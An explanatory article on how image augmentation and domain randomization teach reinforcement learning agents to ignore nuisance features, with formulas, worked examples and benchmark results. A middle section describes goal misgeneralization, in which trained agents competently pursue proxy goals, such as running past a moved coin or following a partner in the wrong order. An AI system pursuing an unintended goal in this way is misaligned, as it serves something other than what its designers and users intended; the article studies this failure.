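# Teaching reinforcement learning agents what to ignore through image augmentation and domain randomization

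## What does it mean for an agent to ignore a feature?

Deep reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A neural network chooses an action in the real world or a simulation and receives a numerical reward based on the result. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that it earns more reward. Researchers call the network and any body it controls an agent. Many agents work from camera images, which include details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a wall or the angle of the light. An agent that relies on these details tends to fail when they change.

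Designers commonly use two methods to teach an agent to ignore features. Image augmentation alters an observation after it has been recorded or rendered, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the agent trains on the altered copy. Domain randomization changes the simulator itself by repeatedly sampling settings such as textures, lighting, layout or friction during training. In both methods, the designer decides that certain features should make no difference, and training pushes the agent towards treating them that way. That decision may be mistaken, and we need a few definitions to say exactly how.

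### A robot, a mug and a wall

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot trained at the factory. Its owner tells it to get a mug. The robot has handled ceramic and metal mugs, but this one is glass. For simplicity, suppose a mug can be ceramic or glass and the kitchen wall can be any colour.

The state consists of the facts about the world that affect what happens next, such as where the robot, the mug and the furniture are. The robot can't access the state directly and instead receives an observation, here a camera image. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as o = φ_c(s), where the rendering function φ turns the state s into the image o. The context c, their word for peripheral parameters such as background colour, changes how the image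 looks without changing the task. Researchers often treat a short stack of consecutive images as if it were the state, so the formulas below apply image changes directly to s.

An action is what the robot does at one step, such as turning left or closing its gripper. The reward is the number that follows, say 1 when the mug reaches its owner and 0 at every other step. The reward signal defines the agent's goal, in the account of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, while the value function measures performance in the long run. The long run here means the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

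r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the agent's first action is a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. Many algorithms train a policy, called the actor, alongside a value function, called the critic.

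### Nuisance features and task-relevant features

Invariance is a property of a function. Let g be anything the agent computes from an input x, and let f be a change to that input, such as repainting the wall in the image. Then g is invariant to f if

g(x) = g(f(x)) for every x.

An agent ignores a feature, such as the colour of a wall, if its output stays the same when that feature changes. The agent is then said to be invariant to the feature. A network can encode the wall's colour in its inner layers and still be invariant to it, as long as the colour doesn't affect the output. Invariance alone doesn't make an agent useful, since a robot that drives straight ahead whatever its camera shows is invariant to every visual feature.

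Whether an invariance is good or bad depends on the kind of feature it covers. The value of a task-relevant feature changes the reward or the right action, while the value of a nuisance feature should affect neither. The colour of the wall is a nuisance feature on any sensible reading of the request.

It is harder to say whether the robot should ignore the mug's material. If the owner wants all mugs handled alike, and the glass one has roughly the size and shape of the ceramic ones, the robot can ignore material and reuse the movements it already knows. But Peng and colleagues point out that the owner may regard the glass object as a cup, in which case material determines whether the robot has done what it was told. Two kitchens could be physically identical and produce the same camera images, yet material would be irrelevant in one and decisive in the other because the reward differs. Material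 can also matter because it affects which actions work. If glass slips out of a grip that holds ceramic, the robot needs to distinguish them even when the owner would accept either.

Somebody therefore has to judge which features are a nuisance, because the images alone can't settle it, and those judgements can seem odd to others. Ma and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate task-irrelevant context, and list the style of the background buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking at the side of the road. The first two seem safe to ignore, but many drivers would slow down for people at the roadside.

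### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

An augmentation is harmless, in principle, if it alters only nuisance features. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) gives this idea a formal shape, the optimality-invariant transformation, and defines it as a change to the state that preserves the Q-values: Q(s, a) = Q(f(s), a). Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, state it for the value function and the policy separately:

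V(s) = V(f(s)) and π(a|s) = π(a|f(s))

for every state s, every action a and every random setting of the transformation, such as the position of a crop. V and π should be read here as the optimal value function and the optimal policy. A half-trained network may happen to give the same output for two images, and that would say nothing about whether the change was safe.

Either equation can hold without the other. If a mirror flip produces another possible kitchen, the mug is as far away as before, so V is unchanged and the first equation holds. But the best action switches from turning left to turning right, so the second fails. The reverse happens when the owner accepts a glass mug but values it at half a ceramic one. If the house has only one mug, the robot should fetch it whatever its material, so changing it from ceramic to glass leaves π the same but halves V. Preserving Q for every action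 guarantees both equations, because the optimal value is the largest Q in a state and the best action is the one that attains it.

Image classifiers tolerate horizontal flips well, because a mirrored picture of a dog still shows a dog, but flips can mislead a reinforcement learning agent. Raileanu and colleagues point out that flipping an observation reverses the rewards for left and right, so the agent receives a misleading signal unless the designer flips the actions too. *rQdia* (2025) makes the same point about rotation, for an agent that earns its reward by moving right. Colour changes can cause a similar problem. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that must reach a red goal. An augmentation that changes the goal's colour makes the image inconsistent with the reward.

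So a transformation is optimality-invariant only for a given task, and often only within a given range. According to Ma and colleagues, random cropping is optimality-invariant in most robot control environments because the robot is in the centre of the image and the crop removes only the edges. But if a kitchen robot needs to find a mug at the edge of the image, cropping could remove the mug.

A designer cannot directly check the equations before relying on them. As Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024) note in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal policy is unknown while the agent is still learning. Designers instead assume that a set of transformations leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and steer learning towards policies that are invariant to that set. Because the assumption is an input to training, a designer can supply a mistaken one as easily as a correct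 one.

### When two features always occur together

It would be convenient to drop the assumption and have the agent learn from data what to ignore, and sometimes this works. If the robot meets ceramic mugs, glass mugs and ceramic bowls, and earns reward only for mugs, it can learn from the reward that material makes no difference.

Reward can't teach an agent which of two features to ignore if the features always occur together in training. Suppose that every mug in the training kitchens is ceramic and nothing else is. "Bring the mug" and "bring the ceramic object" then pick out the same thing, so any policy that earns full reward under one instruction also earns it under the other. Adding more kitchens of the same kind would not change this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both do well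 on the training data but differ on the test data. Which of the two training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose that the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal in training, and that pursuing the second goal can lead to very poor results by the standard of the first. Then the procedure may output an agent that pursues the second goal outside the training distribution. The result shows that this can happen, not how often, and real training procedures are more likely to produce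 some solutions than others.

An agent can strongly prefer one feature to another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Leaving aside cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, over 102 trials. The training reward had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape. Whether the agent was wrong depends on whether its designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, which the training data didn't specify either. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict such preferences from an agent's training history, which is still a research question.

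A proxy goal is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training. For example, "bring the ceramic object" is a proxy for "bring the mug". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise in terms of levels, which are particular settings of the environment, such as one kitchen layout. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy in a level is also optimal for the true goal there, training in that level never discourages optimal pursuit of the proxy. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. An example is a kitchen with a glass mug and a ceramic vase, if the owner counts glass mugs as mugs.

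For that same owner, the robot that has learned to select ceramic objects is invariant to the wrong feature. It ignores shape, which is task-relevant, and responds to material, which is a nuisance.

If such a robot carries the vase to its owner in a real home, steering around the coffee table, it exhibits goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Langosco and colleagues showed this with a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin was at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. A robot that crashes into the table when it sees an unfamiliar glass mug is instead simply incompetent.

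Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent. When its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by staying idle or moving randomly, so its skill at following lowered its score.

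Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the agent has a desire or an inner representation of a goal. To count as misgeneralizing its goal, the agent must also have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. A robot physically unable to lift glass does not misgeneralize its goal by leaving the glass mug on the shelf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers or users supply is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reward in training was correct.

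### Where an invariance sits, and who put it there

An agent's policy can be invariant to a feature, so that a robot moves the same way whatever the colour of the wall. Its value function can also be invariant, so that its estimate of future reward stays the same. One invariance does not guarantee the other: Raileanu and colleagues add a separate training penalty for each, and Langosco and colleagues found that a single agent's actor (its policy) and critic (its value function) had learned different proxy goals.

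A learned reward, which is a reward function fitted to human data such as comparisons, demonstrations or videos, can also ignore a feature. A mistake there is harder to notice. If the policy wrongly ignores material but the reward is correct, the designer can see reward drop whenever the robot brings the wrong vessel, provided training includes such cases. If the learned reward ignores material, both vessels score the same, so training doesn't push the policy to tell them apart, and the designer sees no drop when the robot brings the wrong one.

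The designer usually decides what the agent should ignore. Mozifian and colleagues note that people often choose which aspects of a simulation to vary, and they propose a causal test for whether a given variation is valid. An algorithm can make some of these choices. Raileanu and colleagues use a program that chooses among eight image transformations based on the return the agent has recently earned with each. This can reveal that flipping images hurts performance, but not what the owner thinks of glass mugs if that preference never affects the training reward.

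The remaining source of invariances is the people who use the agent. Peng and colleagues show a user the robot's failed attempt beside an imagined successful one that differs in a single feature, such as ceramic instead of glass, and ask whether that feature should matter. An invariance based on such an answer, or on a person's demonstration, is an elicited invariance. Eliciting invariances takes some of the user's time and covers only the features that somebody thought to ask about.

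## How does image augmentation teach an agent to ignore visual changes?

Image augmentation requires no input from the people who will use the agent. The designer picks a transformation, such as shifting the image a few pixels to one side, and the training algorithm teaches the agent to ignore it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee et al., 2020) compared ten transformations, most of them familiar from computer vision. The table below merges a few variants and adds overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020). Using any transformation in the table means assuming that the agent can safely ignore what it changes.

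| Transformation | What it does to the image | What it treats as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Keeps a random patch, such as 84 × 84 pixels out of 100 × 100 | Exact position in the frame, and whatever lies at the edges |
| Shift | Moves the whole picture a few pixels | Exact position in the frame |
| Colour jitter | Adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness | Exact shade and brightness |
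| Grayscale | Removes colour from some of the images | All colour |
| Cutout | Covers a small random patch with black or a random colour | Any one small region |
| Flip | Mirrors the picture | The difference between left and right |
| Rotation | Turns the picture, by a few degrees or by a multiple of 90 | The tilt of the camera |
| Random convolution | Passes the picture through a filter with random weights | Colour and some fine texture |
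| Overlay | Blends in an unrelated photograph | Whatever the photograph adds |

Some of these claims are much stronger than others. Shifting an 84-pixel-wide image by up to four pixels leaves nearly everything visible. Converting it to grayscale can make a red mug and a green one look identical, which is harmless only if the task doesn't depend on the mug's color.

An agent usually sees a few consecutive frames at once so it can judge how fast things are moving. Laskin and colleagues therefore apply the same random setting to every frame in the stack and draw a new one for the next training example. If the program shifted each frame by a different amount, a mug standing on a table would seem to move.

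### Training directly on altered images

Laskin and colleagues call their method RAD. It leaves the underlying learning algorithm alone and changes only the images that go into it. The easiest case to follow is an agent that learns from a replay buffer, which is a store of past steps. Each entry holds an image s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r and the next image s′. The critic improves its estimate Q(s, a) by moving it towards a target:

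y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take on seeing s′. In practice, a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the Q on the right, so that the target doesn't change abruptly as the critic learns.

RAD draws a batch of entries, randomly alters the images in each one and runs the usual update. Suppose a stored step shows the gripper closing on a mug. On one pass the program shifts the image to the left, on another it shifts it to the right, and each time the critic moves its estimate towards roughly the same target. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, has no term for invariance. But a network can fit all the copies only by giving them similar values. Hu and colleagues call this implicit regularization. (Regularization is any pressure that keeps a network from fitting the accidents of its training data.)

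*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* describes a close relative called DrQ, short for data-regularized Q, which averages over several altered copies. One update of the critic goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of stored steps (s, a, r, s′).
2. Make K randomly shifted copies of each s′, choose an action for each copy, and average the critic's estimates to get the target: y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(fₖ(s′), a′ₖ).
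3. Make M randomly shifted copies of each s and move the critic's estimate for every copy towards that target, by reducing (1/M) Σₘ (Q(fₘ(s), a) − y)².

The actor then trains on shifted images too. When the agent is out collecting experience, however, it sees the ordinary picture.

Averaging makes the target less noisy. Say the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the critic outputs 0.7 for one shifted copy of s′ and 0.9 for another. Using a single copy would give a target of 0.69 or 0.89, depending on which one was drawn, while averaging the two gives 0.79. The standard version of DrQ sets K and M to 2. With both set to 1, DrQ differs from RAD only in the choice of transformation and a few settings.

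### Faster learning in the same surroundings

Both methods produced large gains on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of tasks for simulated bodies, such as walking or balancing a pole. The base algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which suits continuous actions such as the force on a joint. Laskin and colleagues ran each of six tasks ten times, with a different random seed each time. On Walker Walk, in which a two-legged figure has to walk, RAD scored 918 out of a possible 1,000 after 500,000 simulator steps, while SAC without augmentation scored 42. On the other five tasks, plain SAC scored between 145 and 419, and RAD between 728 and 974. RAD used crops on Walker Walk and shifts on the rest.

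Laskin and colleagues also ran SAC on the exact positions and velocities of the joints instead of images. That version scored 948 on Walker Walk, only slightly more than RAD. The difference was much larger earlier in training, when it scored 891 to RAD's 504 after 100,000 steps. Augmentation made learning from images far quicker, but still slower than learning from the joint data.

Shifting training images by a few pixels can help an agent a great deal, even though it will never have to cope with shifted images. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* suggests that the shifts help by reducing overfitting. It tested SAC with five encoders, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Without augmentation, performance fell as the encoder grew, as one would expect if larger networks were memorizing the few images available.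 With shifts of up to four pixels, all five performed about equally well.

Cropping hides the edges of an image and moves what remains. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately and found that moving the whole image without hiding any of it gave the benefit, while hiding the edges alone had little effect. In some cases, two extra pixels of room to move were enough. They also mapped which parts of the image most strongly activated the encoder. Without augmentation it was mainly the walker's forward knee, and with crops or shifts it was the outline of the whole body. This fits the idea that augmentation discourages reliance on a single detail that happens to work, although a map of the encoder's activity doesn't prove what the policy uses.

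Augmentation helps agents learn Atari games as well as control simulated bodies. DrQ, with K and M set to 1, raised the median score across 26 games from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The agents had only 100,000 steps to learn each game. For Atari, the augmentation also varied the brightness of the image slightly.

These experiments tested agents in the same environment they had trained in, without changing how it looked. The scores therefore measure how quickly an agent learns a task, and give little evidence of how well it would do in a place that looks different, such as another kitchen.

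### Why PPO needs a different treatment

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used algorithm, has no replay buffer of old experience. It collects a fresh batch of steps with its current policy, π_old, and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update the policy no longer matches the one that chose the actions. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio,

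π(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

and multiplies it by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Raileanu and colleagues argue that RAD breaks this correction. The agent chose its action after seeing the original image, but RAD evaluates the new policy on the altered one, so the ratio becomes π(a|f(s)) / π_old(a|s). Suppose the robot closes its gripper with probability 0.8 when it sees the original image and 0.2 when it sees a recoloured copy. The ratio is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, even though the policy has not been updated.

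A wrong ratio harms training because PPO uses the ratio to limit each update. In Raileanu and colleagues' settings, an action stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 0.8 or 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours. If closing the gripper turned out badly, the update should make it less likely. But its ratio of 0.25 is already below 0.8, so the bad outcome has no effect, as if earlier updates had already made closing less likely. Opening the gripper, the only other action, has probability 0.2 on the original and 0.8 on the copy, for a ratio of 4. A good outcome from opening would have no effect, while a bad one would count four times as much as it should.

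Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator doesn't help either. The ratio again starts at 1, but π_old(a|f(s)) is not the probability with which the agent chose the action, because the agent saw only the original image when it acted.

Raileanu and colleagues instead leave PPO's own objective on the original images and add two penalties. They call the result DrAC, for data-regularized actor-critic. The penalties are

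G_π = KL[π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s))] and G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²,

and training maximizes J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V), with α set to 0.1. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they match. In the gripper example it comes to

0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83.

If the altered image had produced probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty would have been only about 0.03, so the term mainly penalizes large disagreements. Similarly, value estimates of 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for the copy would add a penalty of 0.16. Raileanu and colleagues treat the outputs for the original image as fixed in these calculations, so the penalties move the network's response to the altered image towards its response to the original without pulling a good response towards a bad one.

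Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels drawn from the full range. Averaged over the games and ten seeds, with PPO's score set to 100, RAD scored 131 on the test levels and DrAC scored 138. Both used the best augmentation for each game, which the researchers identified by its performance on test levels, so the comparison with PPO favors both methods. The advantage is small, at least for DrAC, which still scored 133 with crops on every game.

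The seven-point gap between RAD and DrAC is less impressive, given standard deviations of about ten. The penalties mattered more when the augmentation was harsh. With grayscale and random convolution on three of the games, RAD fell well below plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat it. This supports the objection to RAD's ratio, since the damage should be worst where altering the image changes the policy's output most. Both penalties contribute. The policy penalty alone gave 127 and the value penalty alone gave 115.

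Raileanu and colleagues tested directly whether augmentation makes agents invariant to backgrounds, since higher scores alone don't show this. They took images from training levels, swapped in backgrounds from other Procgen games and compared each agent's action probabilities before and after. On a measure where 0 means no change, PPO averaged 0.25, RAD 0.19 and a version of DrAC that selected its augmentations automatically 0.16. The agents trained with augmentation were less sensitive to the background, but it still noticeably changed their action probabilities.

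### Strong augmentation and changed surroundings

Hansen and Wang distinguish between weak and strong augmentation. Weak augmentation, such as a random crop, can speed up learning but does little for an agent's performance in new surroundings. Strong augmentation, such as random convolution, improves that performance but slows learning. People who say augmentation "improves generalization" often don't distinguish between the two.

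Laskin and colleagues' results on Procgen show that the best transformation depends on what will be different when the agent is deployed. The results cover only three games, with three runs for each setting. In BigFish, crops raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7, while random convolution cut it to 1.2. In a modified version of CoinRun, a platform game, agents trained on half of the visual themes and were tested on the rest. There, random convolution and colour jitter helped more than crops.

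Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed random convolution in 2019 under the name network randomization. A layer with random weights recolours the image, and an added penalty keeps the agent's internal features stable when the colours change. Random convolution is not a safe default, since it scored 78 on the test levels against PPO's 100 when Raileanu and colleagues ran it on all 16 Procgen games.

The trade-off between success in the training scene and success in new ones is easiest to see with a simulated robot arm that has to move its gripper above a red mark. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang trained the arm with DrQ in one fixed scene and tested it in 25 others with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. When small image shifts were the only augmentation, the arm succeeded every time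 in the training scene and 60% of the time in the new ones. Adding random convolution lowered success to 59% in the training scene but raised it to 77% in the new ones.

Hansen and Wang's method, SODA (soft data augmentation), tries to get the second effect without the first. The policy learns only from ordinary images, and a separate exercise teaches the encoder to ignore strong changes. (Ordinary here means cropped at random, since SODA applies weak augmentation throughout.) The exercise runs after every second update of the policy:

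1. Alter an image o to produce o′.
2. Encode o′, compress the result to 100 numbers, and have a small network use them to predict what the original image would have produced.
3. Pass the original o through a slowly updated copy of the encoder to get the correct answer.
4. Scale both lists of numbers to the same length and adjust the encoder to reduce the squared distance between them.

An encoder could do this exercise perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, but it would be useless. Hansen and Wang argue that the policy's own training discourages this, because the policy shares the encoder and needs information about where things are. Separating the two kinds of training also improved results on two walker tasks. The agent learned more slowly and performed worse at the end when random convolution was used in the policy's training as well as in the encoder's exercise.

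Stable training still doesn't guarantee transfer. On a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube, SODA with random convolution did about as well as plain SAC in the training scene, with returns of 14.4 and 14.5. In scenes with random colours, its return fell to 1.4, while plain SAC's fell to 7.2. SODA with overlay reached 18.0 in those scenes, even though the overlaid photographs show unrelated places and look nothing like a recoloured robot scene. Hansen and Wang suspect that random convolution covers too few kinds of variation and misses, for instance, local colour changes.

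Hansen and colleagues (2021) examined why strong augmentation disrupts learning from a replay buffer. One cause is that recolouring s′ makes the target y depend on which colours were chosen, so the critic is trained towards a value that keeps changing. The altered images can also dominate the updates while the critic still fits them poorly, which makes its estimates for ordinary images worse too.

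Their algorithm, SVEA, computes y from the ordinary s′ and then trains the critic on ordinary and altered copies of s together:

½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s), a) − y)²

Suppose the critic gives 0.8 for the ordinary next image, 0.3 under one recolouring and 1.1 under another. With no reward at this step and γ at 0.99, DrQ with a single copy could set the target at 0.30 or 1.09. SVEA sets it at 0.79 regardless of the recolouring, and trains the critic to predict that value for both copies of the current image. The actor trains only on ordinary images and gets its invariance from the encoder it shares with the critic. As with SODA, the ordinary images still have small random shifts.

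SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and augmentation. DrQ could match it by averaging over more copies, but took about six times as long to run. The table below gives Walker Walk scores, averaged over five runs, for agents trained in one fixed scene and then tested with either random colours or video backgrounds.

| Method | Transformation | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
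|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Crop | 400 | 606 |
| DrQ | Shift | 520 | 682 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 697 | 635 |
| SODA | Overlay | 692 | 768 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 760 | 612 |
| SVEA | Overlay | 749 | 819 |

Scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 145 for SVEA with random convolution, so the smaller gaps mean little. But RAD and DrQ clearly do poorly under random colours, and the same happens on the other four tasks. Methods that nearly solve Walker Walk in familiar surroundings can lose about half their score when the colours change. Random convolution helps with new colours but not, on this task, with moving backgrounds, whereas overlay helps with both.

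SVEA also eased the trade-off on the robot arm. With random convolution, it reached the red mark every time in the training scene and 89% of the time in new scenes. On the harder task of pushing a cube to the mark, SVEA succeeded 72% of the time in training and 48% in new scenes, compared with 76% and 26% for DrQ with shifts alone. An arm that fails about half the time when details such as lighting change is not ready for home use, and these tests were all in simulation.

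### Tilted cameras, and where the methods stand

SODA and SVEA both rely on the encoder to filter out strong changes before the policy sees them. In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) distinguish photometric changes, which affect colour and light, from geometric changes, which move pixels, and show that SVEA's version of this assumption fails for geometric ones. The usual convolutional encoder can learn to give the same output when a wall changes from white to blue, but its output changes when the image is rotated because it preserves the location of each feature. SVEA's actor has trained only on upright images, so it has never learned what to do with the output for a tilted one.

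Even with colour changes, SVEA can leave the actor sensitive to what it should ignore. Its loss requires the critic's final estimate to be stable, and the critic can achieve that in its own layers after the encoder. The actor doesn't share those layers, so they don't make its actions stable.

Their remedy, SADA, also trains the actor on altered images, with safeguards. The actor chooses actions for both ordinary and altered copies, but the critic judges those actions from the ordinary image alone. The critic itself trains on both copies, with a target computed from the ordinary next image, as in SVEA. Almuzairee and colleagues also built a benchmark with 12 kinds of visual change, including rotated and shifted views. They report that SADA trained far more stably and generalized much better across these changes, and that earlier methods largely failed on the geometric tests. Nobody had noticed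 this failure because earlier benchmarks mostly changed colours and backgrounds.

Rotation is a fair test for a simulated walker, but not for an agent that earns its reward by moving right. The walker's actions are forces on its joints, and tilting the camera doesn't change which forces keep it upright.

Hu and colleagues, also in 2024, prove that adding an invariance penalty to the critic, slightly different from DrAC's, is equivalent to training it on altered images with the original mixed in more often. The choice between RAD's approach and DrAC's therefore matters less for the critic than it appears to. It matters more for the actor, because the actor learns from the critic, and training it on altered images makes it invariant only once the critic is already invariant. They therefore recommend an explicit KL penalty on the policy, much like DrAC's, and simple transformations for the target.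 They also note that DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ, dropped the averaging over several target copies.

By then these groups largely agreed. Small shifts take little compute and speed up learning, so they can be used everywhere. Overlay and other strong transformations are for agents that will face new surroundings, and should not be used in computing the target.

Editing recorded images can't reproduce every difference between environments. An edit can repaint a wall, but it can't show what would have happened if the wall had been somewhere else. Laskin and colleagues tried eight augmentations on Jumper, a Procgen game in which the agent has to find its way around. With 200 training levels, none of the augmentations beat plain PPO. They attributed this to the test levels having different layouts as well as different decoration.

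## How does domain randomization work, and what does it teach?

Domain randomization changes a simulator's description of the scene, for example by moving a wall. The description covers the whole scene, including where things are, how heavy they are and where the light comes from. The simulator computes both the image and the physics from it, so changing it can alter both what the agent sees and what its actions do.

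Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as the colour of the wall, the height of the table and the friction between table and mug. The designer picks a distribution p(ξ), usually by giving each setting a range. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the program draws a new ξ, and the agent trains in the resulting world. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over these worlds:

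π_DR = argmax_π E_{ξ∼p} [V^π_ξ(s₁)]

Here V^π_ξ(s₁) is the value of the starting state s₁ under policy π when the settings are ξ. As with RAD, no term in the formula rewards invariance. A policy can ignore a nuisance feature such as wall colour without losing value, but if a setting changes which action is right, the best policy takes account of it whenever it can.

The simulated worlds don't have to look real. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as making these worlds so varied that real observations are just another case.

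### From painted corridors to a pushed puck

Early experiments mostly randomized appearance. In *CAD2RL* (2016), Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a policy to fly a small quadrotor through indoor corridors without hitting anything, using images from a single camera. The training images all came from computer models of hallways, with random textures, lighting and furniture. The policy then flew a real quadrotor in real buildings without any real-world training. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, credit this work with the first such "zero-shot" transfer by visual randomization.

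In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate an object on a table. They used simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and varied the lights, camera and clutter. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter. It only predicted positions, and separate software planned the arm's movements.

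In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead. A robot arm had to push a puck across a table to a target. For each training episode, the simulator drew new values for settings such as the masses of the arm's parts and the puck's mass and friction. A recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, controlled the arm. After training only in simulation, it reliably pushed a real puck to its target.

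Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, follow an earlier survey in dividing domain randomization into visual and dynamics randomization. It helps to treat layout separately, because moving an object changes both the image and the movement needed to reach it. (Moving the coin in a video game is layout randomization too, though there the question is which goal the agent learns.)

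| Kind | Example | What the best policy does when the setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Colour of the wall | Acts as before |
| Layout | Height of the table | Sees the new height and reaches accordingly |
| Dynamics | Friction under the mug | Works out the friction from earlier pushes, if it has a memory |

Only the first row describes an invariance.

### Ignoring friction or working it out

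Suppose the kitchen robot has to slide a mug to a mark on a table. The table's friction is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the right push equals the friction. Tables with either friction look identical, and the robot's penalty is the squared error of its push.

A robot without memory has to use the same push on both tables. If it pushes with force a, its expected penalty is

½(a − 1)² + ½(a − 3)² = (a − 2)² + 1.

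The best the robot can do is push with a force of 2, which gives a penalty of 1, and more training won't lower that. Its policy is invariant to friction, but it pushes too hard on one table and too softly on the other.

A robot with memory can start with the same push of 2. If the mug slides past the mark, the friction is 1, and if it stops short, the friction is 3. Every later push on that table can then be exactly right. Over ten pushes, its average penalty is 0.1, compared with 1 for the robot without memory. Its later pushes depend on friction, as they should, because friction is relevant to the task.

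Both robots maximize the same objective over the same distribution. Randomization can produce either invariance or adaptation, depending on whether the agent can find out the setting's value and how often that value changes. If the simulator drew a new friction before every push, the first push would give no information about the friction in the second, and the robot with memory would go back to pushing with a force of 2.

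OpenAI found signs of adaptation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A recurrent policy trained entirely in simulation turned the faces of a real cube with a human-like robot hand, while a standard solving program chose the moves. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. In simulation, the researchers wiped the policy's memory or changed the physics partway through an attempt. The policy slowed down and then sped up again, as expected if it was relearning how the cube and hand behaved.

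### How wide should the ranges be?

In the earliest work, designers chose wide ranges that looked reasonable and sampled uniformly from them. This is still common, but an agent may fail to learn anything if the simulator varies too much from the start.

OpenAI's automatic domain randomization adjusts how far each setting can vary according to the agent's performance. Each setting starts at a single value. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and records how well the agent does there. The range grows by a step if performance is above an upper threshold and shrinks if it is below a lower one. The designer still chooses which settings to vary, and the range an agent can handle may be much wider or narrower than the range it will meet in reality.

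Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a simpler curriculum in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They start randomizing once the agent's success rate in evaluation passes a threshold, then weight each predefined range by 1 − λ^T, where T is the number of episodes. With λ = 0.99, for example, the weight reaches 63% after 100 episodes and 95% after 300, so the ranges widen quickly and then level off. They varied appearance, lighting and camera position, but not dynamics.

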